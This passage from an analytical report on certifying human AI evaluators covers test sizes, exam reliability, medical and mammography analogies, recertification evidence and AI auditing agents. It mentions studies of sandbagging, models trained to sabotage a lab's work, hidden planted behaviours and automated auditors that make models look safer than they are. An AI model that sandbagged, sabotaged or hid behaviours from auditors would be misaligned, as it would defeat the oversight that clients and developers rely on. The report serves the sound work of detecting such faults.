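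Keller had a little over a day for each model. At that rate, she would need about 22 working days for the short version, with 20 models, and more than three months for the long version, with 60. The sandbagging team initially had 32 person-hours per model, and at that rate one person would need almost a year for 60 models. Allowing 90 minutes per model would cut the long version to 90 hours, but the auditors who had 90 minutes in the sabotage study did little better than chance.

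A certifier could save time by giving everyone ten faulty models and adding more only for candidates near the pass mark. It could also replace some of the models with smaller exercises, such as finding the error in a set of results. These might take an hour each, but candidates would not have to decide what to test. Or it could settle for excluding very weak candidates, for which ten models are enough. An evaluator who finds 40% of faults has about a 1% chance of passing the 8-out-of-10 test.

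### Why work records cannot replace a test

Judging evaluators on their regular work would save the cost of a test, but that work probably includes too few grave faults to show who can find them. If one system in 100 has a grave fault, 300 audits will include about three such systems. Keller does a dozen evaluations a year, so she would need 25 years, on average, to encounter three, and there is a 5% chance that she would encounter none in that time.

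Three faults would be too few to distinguish strong evaluators from weak ones reliably. An evaluator who finds 70% of faults has a 34% chance of finding all three, and one who finds 90% has a 73% chance. Someone who cleared every system without looking would be right about 99% of them. In practice, the certifier might not know that the faults existed.

When faults are rare, false alarms also matter more than they appear to in a test. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of projects were sabotaged and their auditors were just as accurate, only 1.6% of the auditors' warnings would be correct. Out of 10,000 projects, the auditors would flag about 55 sabotaged ones and 3,435 honest ones. A client with mostly sound models may therefore care more about the false alarm rate than the detection rate.

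Records are better evidence about minor faults, which are common enough to count, and about whether an evaluator documents the work properly. A large firm could also collect enough cases to learn something about its staff as a group.

### Clinical skills exams

Medical schools have tried to reduce the effect of luck on practical exams by dividing them into many short tasks. In an objective structured clinical examination, candidates move between stations, where they might question an actor playing a patient or interpret an X-ray. The same candidate often does well at one station and badly at another, so the total score still depends partly on which stations the examiners chose.

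A test's reliability, a number between 0 and 1, is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between candidates rather than from chance. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* tested 13 trainee surgeons at eight stations and found a reliability of 0.7. It estimated that the test would need 14 stations to get above 0.8.

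A standard formula gives the same answer. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long, made up of similar tasks, has reliability:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Going from eight stations to 14 raises the test's reliability from 0.70 to 0.80. Reaching 0.90 would take about 31 stations. If evaluators are as inconsistent between models as these surgeons were between stations, a test using Keller's nine models would have a reliability of about 0.72.

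Other exams vary around these figures. *Formative assessment of practical skills with peer-assessors* reports 0.82 for a general medicine exam, adjusted to ten stations, compared with 0.51 to 0.80 in earlier studies. A review of dental exams, *Assessment architecture, scoring, and evidence of quality in objective structured clinical examinations*, found values from about 0.61 to 0.86. These exams can include ten or more stations because each station usually takes minutes. An AI evaluator might need a day to find out whether a model is hiding an ability, and splitting that day into short stations would remove much of what makes the work difficult.

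A reliable exam may still not be worth its cost. The United States suspended Step 2 Clinical Skills, the part of its medical licensing exam in which students examined actors playing patients, during the pandemic and abandoned it in 2021. About 95% of American students passed at the first attempt, and most of the others passed when they tried again. The exam cost about $1,300, plus travel to one of five cities. Students therefore paid roughly $26,000 in fees for each first-attempt failure. Critics thought this was far too much for a test that excluded almost nobody and gave students little feedback.

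The exam may still have been useful despite its high pass rate, because medical schools knew their students would face it and some may have taught clinical skills more carefully as a result. AI evaluation has had no such exam, so more people would probably fail the first one. If nearly everyone was passing after a few years, the certifier would have to work out whether evaluators had improved or the test had become too easy.

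### Reading mammograms

Like AI evaluators, radiologists who screen women for breast cancer look for rare, serious problems among many normal cases. Fewer than 1% of screening mammograms show a tumour, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016). But radiologists' mistakes are easier to discover, because a missed cancer often comes to light within a year or two. Researchers can therefore compare radiologists' test scores with their accuracy at work, which nobody can yet do for AI evaluators.

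*Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) made this comparison for 83 American radiologists. Each took one of four tests of 109 mammograms, and 48 of them took a fifth test two years later. Some tests contained 15 cancers and others 30, and the difficulty of the cancers varied.

Tests with 15 hard-to-see cancers best predicted how radiologists performed at work. The share of abnormal cases they caught on those tests had a correlation of 0.46 with the share of cancers they caught at work. By the formula used earlier for hiring tests, about 65% of the better-scoring half would also be in the better half at work. For correctly clearing healthy women, the correlation was only 0.24, which puts that figure at about 58%. On tests with 30 cancers, the correlations were close to zero. Three earlier, smaller studies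 that Miglioretti and colleagues summarise also gave mixed results, with several correlations between about 0.3 and 0.6 and others near zero.

Some of this weakness comes from the work records rather than the tests. Even the radiologists with enough cases to be included in the study had read an average of only 26 mammograms with cancer in three years. A radiologist whose true detection rate is 87%, the average in the study, could by chance find anywhere from about 74% to 100% of the cancers in those 26 mammograms. This random variation makes any test look less accurate than it is.

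The luck of a small sample cannot explain why the tests with more cancers did worse, since 30 cases should measure skill better than 15. Radiologists may behave differently when cancers are common. Chen and Howe describe evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare, so a test with many cancers might not measure the vigilance the job requires. The 0.46 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.69, so the difference between the two kinds of test may be smaller than it looks.

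If the difference is real, it creates a serious problem for AI evaluation, because a certifier would need many faulty models to reduce the effect of luck and many more sound ones to keep the test realistic. At 15 faulty cases in 109, a test with 30 faulty models would need 218 models in total. A radiologist can read 109 mammograms fairly quickly, but Keller would need about a year to evaluate 218 models.

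British evidence is more encouraging. Everyone who reads breast screening mammograms in the UK must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that offers sets of 60 cases twice a year (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*). *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance* (Chen, James and Jenkins, 2020) compared the test scores of 452 readers with their records at work. Readers with unusually low scores found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, about 9% fewer than the other readers, who found 7.9.

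A 9% difference matters across thousands of women, and the test identified the weaker group without waiting for cancers to appear. This doesn't show that every low scorer was weak, or that the test could rank two ordinary readers. But a certifier mainly needs to decide who falls below a minimum, so the test may be good enough. British readers also take it repeatedly, and a certifier that combined Keller's results over several years would have a better measure than a single exam.

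Tests may also be useful for training. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers around the year of their first test. Those who caught more of the cancers in the test tended to increase their detection rate at work more (correlation 0.69). The study is small and looks at change, so it does not show that high scorers were better readers to begin with.

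### Who decides the right answer?

*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* explains that the organisers of PERFORMS mark the position of each cancer using biopsy reports, with help from experienced radiologists. A test of AI evaluators would lack this advantage, because there is no equivalent of a biopsy to confirm that a supposedly sound AI model has no faults.

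Answer keys written by experts contain mistakes. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used an automated tool to check two AI benchmarks that people had already reviewed. In one, the tool found 12 defects that the benchmark's makers later confirmed, some of which had made tasks impossible to solve. If an exam had included such a task, a candidate who correctly called it impossible might have lost marks. Shenoy and colleagues faced a similar difficulty because they used honest research as the standard of comparison, and honest researchers also make errors. They think the honest projects reached the right conclusions, but accept that this is a judgement.

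The problem is worse when the question is a matter of opinion, such as whether 40 failed hacking attempts are enough to call a model safe. Suppose a panel answers a set of yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, while Keller is right 90% of the time and her mistakes are unrelated to the panel's. She will agree with the panel on 74% of the questions (72% where both are right and 2% where both are wrong), so a test graded against the panel's answers will give her 74%. A candidate who has learned to predict those answers will score 100%, even though only 80% of them are correct. Courses would then teach people to think like the panel, which would make views in the field even more uniform.

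Expert opinion can still be a useful standard. In the American mammogram study, the correlation of 0.46 came from a test marked against three senior specialists' judgements of which women needed further checks. Those judgements were evidently related to which test-takers found cancers at work. But specialists in breast imaging have had decades of biopsy results to learn from, while experts in AI evaluation rarely find out whether they were right.

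A provider could reduce the problem by basing the pass mark only on cases whose answers it can demonstrate. Kalkar and colleagues would separate the criteria that evaluators can already measure reliably from those they can't, and would have evaluators disclose when no reliable method exists for a question. They also cite the "scientific foundation reviews" of forensic science, which examine how well the evidence supports a method. Such a review could show which methods have enough support to include in the answer key.

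Recording the answer key in advance would stop examiners from adjusting it to suit the results. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) sealed a list of flaws planted in models that predict patient outcomes, then tested whether an AI auditor could find them. The researchers also measured how much each flaw changed a model's predictions. Of the eight flaws that reversed the effect of a symptom or other factor, the auditor missed only the one that changed predictions least on average. With measurements like these, a provider could avoid failing Keller for missing a fault too slight to matter.

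Candidates should also be able to challenge the answer key, and if a challenge succeeds, the provider should re-mark everyone. For questions of judgement, examiners could accept either conclusion and mark the reasoning, and they should preferably come from different backgrounds. This would protect a candidate with an unpopular but well-supported view, although examiners may still find arguments for their own view more convincing.

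The simplest remedy is to drop cases the experts disagree on. That would make the exam easier to defend on appeal, but the remaining cases would tend to be easy, and easy cases are the least useful for telling Keller from a slightly weaker evaluator.

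## How long a credential stays valid as AI changes

Suppose Ruth Keller, the invented candidate, passes a well-made test in 2027 and a client considers hiring her in 2030. By then, companies may be building a different kind of AI system, evaluators may have stopped using the methods she learned, or AI tools may be doing much of the work the test covered. Any of these changes would make her certificate a poorer guide to how well she would do the job, even if she is as capable as she was in 2027.

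### New systems and new methods

Groves and colleagues warn that a certification scheme reflects the field at a single point in time. Developing a scheme carefully takes a long time, so it may certify skills for systems that companies have already replaced. This risk is greatest for the most advanced models, which require different skills from older predictive systems.

Leading labs release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so a three-year certificate would outlast about 18 releases from a single lab. Many new models need much the same tests as the ones before, so the number of releases exaggerates the problem. Keller would have more difficulty if she had learned to evaluate chatbots and the client wanted her to evaluate an agent that writes and runs its own programs, because she would have to examine what the system does over hours of work, as well as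 what it says.

Methods can fail even if the systems stay the same. If researchers showed that the usual test for sandbagging misses most cases, Keller's certificate would immediately lose much of its value, even if it had not expired. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to retire methods when new evidence exposes their limits, but do not say how often the requirements should change. A new law can also make a certificate less valuable if the AI auditor who holds it learned to check compliance with the old one.

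Making the certificate more general only partly solves this. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that a certificate must be general enough to imply competence in a fast-moving field, but also "precise enough that it actually has any meaning at all". A certificate in experimental design might still be accurate in 2030, but the client couldn't tell from it whether Keller can test an agent. The client would learn more from a certificate in one testing tool, but perhaps only for a year.

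### Renewal by attendance, retest or reviewed work

A certifier can try to keep the credential current by requiring Keller to renew it, usually by counting her hours of continuing education, testing her again, or reviewing her recent work. The first method relies on training and the third on demonstrated performance. A retest can belong to either category, depending on whether she has to do an evaluation or only answer questions about one. If a certifier set a demanding practical exam but then renewed on attendance alone, after a few years it would be vouching for people mainly because they had attended courses.

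Doctors usually earn one continuing-education credit per hour. Peri and Eisenberg (2025), in *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*, report the complaint that more hours need not mean better care. Gray, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as a driver for learning*, argue that such requirements get people to take part but cannot show that they are competent. They also note that people are poor at choosing what to study, especially the weakest performers. Most of this group work for the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which runs a competing form of renewal, but they cite evidence that state requirements for continuing education are associated with higher exam scores. For AI evaluators, required attendance has one clear use. If a common method turned out not to work, a certifier could use a compulsory two-hour session to tell every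 certificate holder within weeks.

Retests can reinforce knowledge as well as measure it. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a series of reviews, describes robust evidence that taking a test helps people remember the material. American medical boards used to require an exam every six to ten years, but an earlier review in the series describes how anaesthetists began a pilot in 2014 that spread short questions over the year. The American Board of Internal Medicine now lets doctors answer 30 questions online each quarter and judges the results every five years. This format would suit AI evaluation because a certifier could add a question about a newly discovered failure within months, though it would still test only knowledge.

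Reviewed work stays current almost automatically, because Keller's latest reports cover the latest systems she has tested. The certifier should choose the reports at random, and its reviewers have to be up to date too. If they learned the same outdated method as Keller, they may approve a report that a better-informed reader would reject.

### Did recertification improve American medical care?

Medicine has unusually good evidence on compulsory renewal because the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) stopped issuing lifelong certificates in 1990. Internists (specialists in adult medicine) who already had one could keep it, while those who qualified later had to renew every ten years.

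*Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014) used this change to compare 956 internists certified in 1991, who had to renew in 2001, with 974 certified in 1989, who did not. The researchers looked at the doctors' patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, and counted hospital stays that better outpatient care might have prevented. After the renewal date, the yearly rate rose from 37.9 to 61.8 stays per 1,000 patients in the group that had to renew, and from 37.0 to 61.4 in the other group.

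Requiring doctors to renew made no detectable difference to the increase in hospital stays. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 fewer stays per 1,000 patients to 1.9 more, so a large benefit is unlikely. Yearly costs grew by $167 less per patient among the doctors who had to renew, or 2.5% of the average cost. That saving is worth having, but slower cost growth doesn't by itself show better care.

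In *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, Hayes, Jackson and colleagues compared 71 internists who had time-limited certificates with 34 whose certificates had no expiry date, at four medical centres for military veterans. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of ten measures of care, such as blood pressure control. But the study included so few doctors that it could have missed a moderate difference. For one heart drug, the data were consistent with anything from 43% lower odds of proper use to 90% higher odds.

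*Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status* reports a more favourable result. It compared two groups of internists certified in 1991: 786 who kept up their certification and 474 who did not. Patients of those who kept it up were more likely to get recommended tests. For example, 72.0% of eligible women had mammograms, compared with 67.8% in the other group. After adjustment, doctors who kept up their certification did better on five of the six measures, by 1.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But conscientious doctors may be more likely both to order tests and to keep up their certification, and the Board paid for the study.

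Retest scores seem more informative than whether someone renewed. Gray and colleagues cite research that links higher scores on ABIM's quarterly questions with fewer deaths and readmissions among hospital patients. In *Physician Clinical Knowledge, Practice Infrastructure, and Quality of Care* (2019), a study of 1,301 doctors, a well-organised practice was associated with better care only if the doctor had scored well on the recertification exam. A retest may therefore help identify weak practitioners even if requiring everyone to take it improves nobody. A certifier of AI evaluators could make more use of retests by publishing scores as well as passes.

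Gray and colleagues also surveyed 1,015 hormone specialists who answer the quarterly questions, and 53% said they had changed patient care as a result or planned to, though nobody checked whether they did. Doctors who scored in the bottom quarter were more likely than those in the top quarter to say that feedback had made them study (77% against 60%), but no more likely to report changing their care.

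Renewal is also expensive. *Medical specialty certification in the United States*, a critical article, cites an average cost of $23,607 per general internist over ten years, though the estimate is very uncertain. The weak results on patient care should make a certifier of AI evaluators cautious about imposing such costs, but renewal may be more useful for evaluators because their knowledge probably goes out of date faster than a general internist's.

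### How much of an audit can AI agents do?

AI tools may change Keller's job more than new models do. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three AI agents that carry out parts of an audit. One investigates a model freely, using chat, training data and the model's internals. It played the hidden-aim game that three of four human teams had won, and succeeded 13% of the time alone and 42% when many copies working in parallel pooled their findings. Anthropic had used the game while developing the agent, so its success rate on an unfamiliar problem might be lower.

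Another agent designs, writes and runs evaluations for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its evaluation distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of its failures involved subtle or rare behaviours. The last agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and elicited seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the transcripts to recognise the behaviours.

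Later agents do better on some models. The agent that Sheshadri and colleagues tested on models with planted behaviours usually failed with ordinary chat alone, but with the best tool it succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest type of model. It had ten guesses and needed only one to be correct, whereas a client would be less satisfied with a report that listed one real fault and nine false ones. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so current agents can probably do better.

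Some of the failures may have occurred because the models did not clearly show the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened smaller versions of 13 of these models and found that only seven showed it clearly. The agent investigated the larger versions, where this problem may be less serious.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) show that a person can still catch what an automated audit misses. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A researcher who read the most suspicious transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours.

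The agent had flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two saboteurs individually, then lost them among thousands that showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher knew which ones to read. This result comes from one experienced auditor in one game, and a better agent might soon be able to pick out the right transcripts too. Even so, a certifier would learn more by giving Keller 2,000 transcripts and a misleading summary than by asking her to write the conversations herself.

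Newer tools have gaps that evaluators need to know about. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes Petri, which holds long simulated conversations with a model, and Bloom, which examines particular behaviours in more depth. The paper argues that existing automated auditors make models look safer than they are, because they either refuse to play malicious users or fail to draw out the most harmful results. An evaluator who relied on such a tool could underestimate the danger even when using it correctly.

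Financial auditing has a similar pattern. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), AI agents earned about 93% of the available partial credit on audit workpapers but got only 50% to 55% of the tasks entirely right. Someone has to find the errors in the rest, which may be hard when most of each workpaper is correct.

### What an exam shows when candidates have AI

AI models have been able to pass some professional knowledge exams since at least 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam. In 2024, a speaker at a conference of American medical boards said that reports of AI's performance on certification exams had been "popping up everywhere" (ABMS's *AI’s Potential to Transform Assessments* (2024)). Models have improved greatly since then. A certifier should probably assume that a current model can pass its multiple-choice exam unless testing has shown otherwise.

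If Keller takes such an exam at home without supervision, a pass may show only that she has access to a good model. ABIM lets doctors consult AI tools on its quarterly questions, as they might at work, but warns them not to enter a whole question into a tool. It also monitors for shared questions. The rule against entering whole questions seems hard to enforce, since a doctor could paraphrase them. ABIM has suspended some doctors from the online test for breaking its rules, and requires those with the most serious violations to take a supervised exam instead.

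AI tools weaken other kinds of evidence too:

| Evidence | What AI tools do to it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Completed course | A model may have done the coursework | Marks from supervised exams and practical classes |
| Years of experience | Keller may have spent them on tasks that agents now do | Recent work with current tools |
| Take-home evaluation | An agent may have investigated the model and drafted the report | Questioning Keller about her choices |
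| Supervised practical test | The score reflects the tool as well as Keller | Comparing her score with the tool's own |
| Reviewed work | A polished report no longer suggests a careful author | A log of what she checked and changed |

Certifiers who run supervised practical tests have to decide whether to allow AI. OffSec encourages its use in OSAI, an exam in attacking AI systems, and warns that candidates who refuse it will probably find the exam extremely hard. OffSec forbids help from other people. Encouraging AI use is new for OffSec and an exception to the rules of most of its exams.

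OffSec's choice makes the exam resemble the job, but it also means OSAI certifies a person together with the tools available at the time of the exam. If a model could carry out most of the attack alone, a pass would show little about the person, and someone who could afford a better model would have an advantage.

Better tools also make it harder to tell candidates apart. Suppose a test has ten faulty models and every candidate uses the same tool. If the tool finds six of the faults for anyone who runs it, only the other four can show which candidates are better at finding faults. If next year's tool finds nine, only one fault can show this, and the test provider would need 40 faulty models to have four informative ones again. The provider could instead pick faults that the current tool misses, but it would have to pick new ones after each major improvement. The test would still separate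 candidates who check the tool's false leads from those who don't.

Banning AI would avoid this problem but test Keller under conditions she may never work in. A ban is easier to defend if the aim is to find out whether she knows enough to catch the tool's mistakes, and there is some reason to worry about that. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) studied 71 auditors working both with and without AI help. With it, they often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change. Some of those drafts may have been good enough to accept, so this doesn't prove carelessness, but a signature on such a report is weak evidence of the auditor's own judgement.

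### Ways to keep a certificate meaningful

A certifier could set two exam papers. In the first, Keller would work without AI on fundamentals, such as deciding whether an experiment supports its conclusion. In the second, she would evaluate a model with the AI tools she would use at work, and the material would include an AI-written finding that the certifier knows is wrong. Before each sitting, the certifier could test whether the AI tools can pass the second paper on their own. If they can, the certifier would need to replace it. This option measures the most, but it costs more than a single exam.

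An oral defence would be a cheaper addition to a take-home evaluation or a portfolio. Examiners could ask Keller why she stopped after 40 attempts, or what result would have changed her mind. Someone who had submitted an agent's report without understanding it would struggle to answer. Examiners would have to question candidates in person or supervise them closely, since a model could otherwise suggest answers as they spoke. Examiners might also mark confident speakers too generously, so they would need agreed criteria.

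Short validity periods address changes in AI directly but crudely. If Keller had to repeat a ten-day test every year, she would spend about 4% of her working time on it, and the certifier would need a new set of models each time. With so few evaluators in the field, that time would come out of real evaluations. Renewing a one-year certificate with an old test would be worse, because the certificate would look current even though the test was outdated.

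Certificates tied to a class of system would avoid retesting people on what hasn't changed. Kalkar and colleagues already want an IVO's designation to cover defined categories of work, and the same could apply to individuals. Keller might qualify for chatbots and later take a shorter test for agents that control computers. Airline pilots similarly need a separate rating for each type of large aircraft. But AI systems don't have the clear boundaries that aircraft types do, because a company can turn a chatbot into an agent by connecting it to new software. Somebody would have to decide when Keller needs the second certificate.

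### Skills that age more slowly

Supporters of certificates that last longer can reply that many of the qualities that make a good evaluator hardly change. A comparison without a control group will be weak evidence in 2030, just as it was 50 years ago. Evaluators will still have to keep secrets, declare conflicts of interest and admit when they don't know. On this view, a certifier could certify these qualities for many years and retest only the skills that depend on particular systems.

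The argument is strongest for integrity. No AI tool can take over Keller's responsibility for a misleading report, and her duty to be honest doesn't expire when a lab releases a new model. Exams also measure integrity badly, so a certifier might do better to leave that part of the certificate in force until someone proves misconduct.

Experimental design is a harder case, because AI agents can now do some of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten known faults in AI models, such as deception. The best methods worked in new situations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These faults had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure whether a method worked, but an evaluator looking for an unknown fault often has no such measure.

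*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automation is most dangerous in this kind of work. When nobody can reliably check a result, AI research can look convincing and still contain serious errors that both people and agents miss. This gives clients a reason to want human judgement, but also suggests that human judgement may not be enough. A certifier would have to test whether Keller can find such errors rather than assume she can because she is human.

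People can also lose skills that stay relevant. Peri and Eisenberg note that doctors' practical skills and results tend to decline with time since certification. If Keller lets agents design her experiments for five years, she may lose the ability to notice a bad design, even though the principles haven't changed since she passed. Holders of a long-lasting certificate in fundamentals would therefore still need an occasional check without AI, perhaps a few supervised questions a year.
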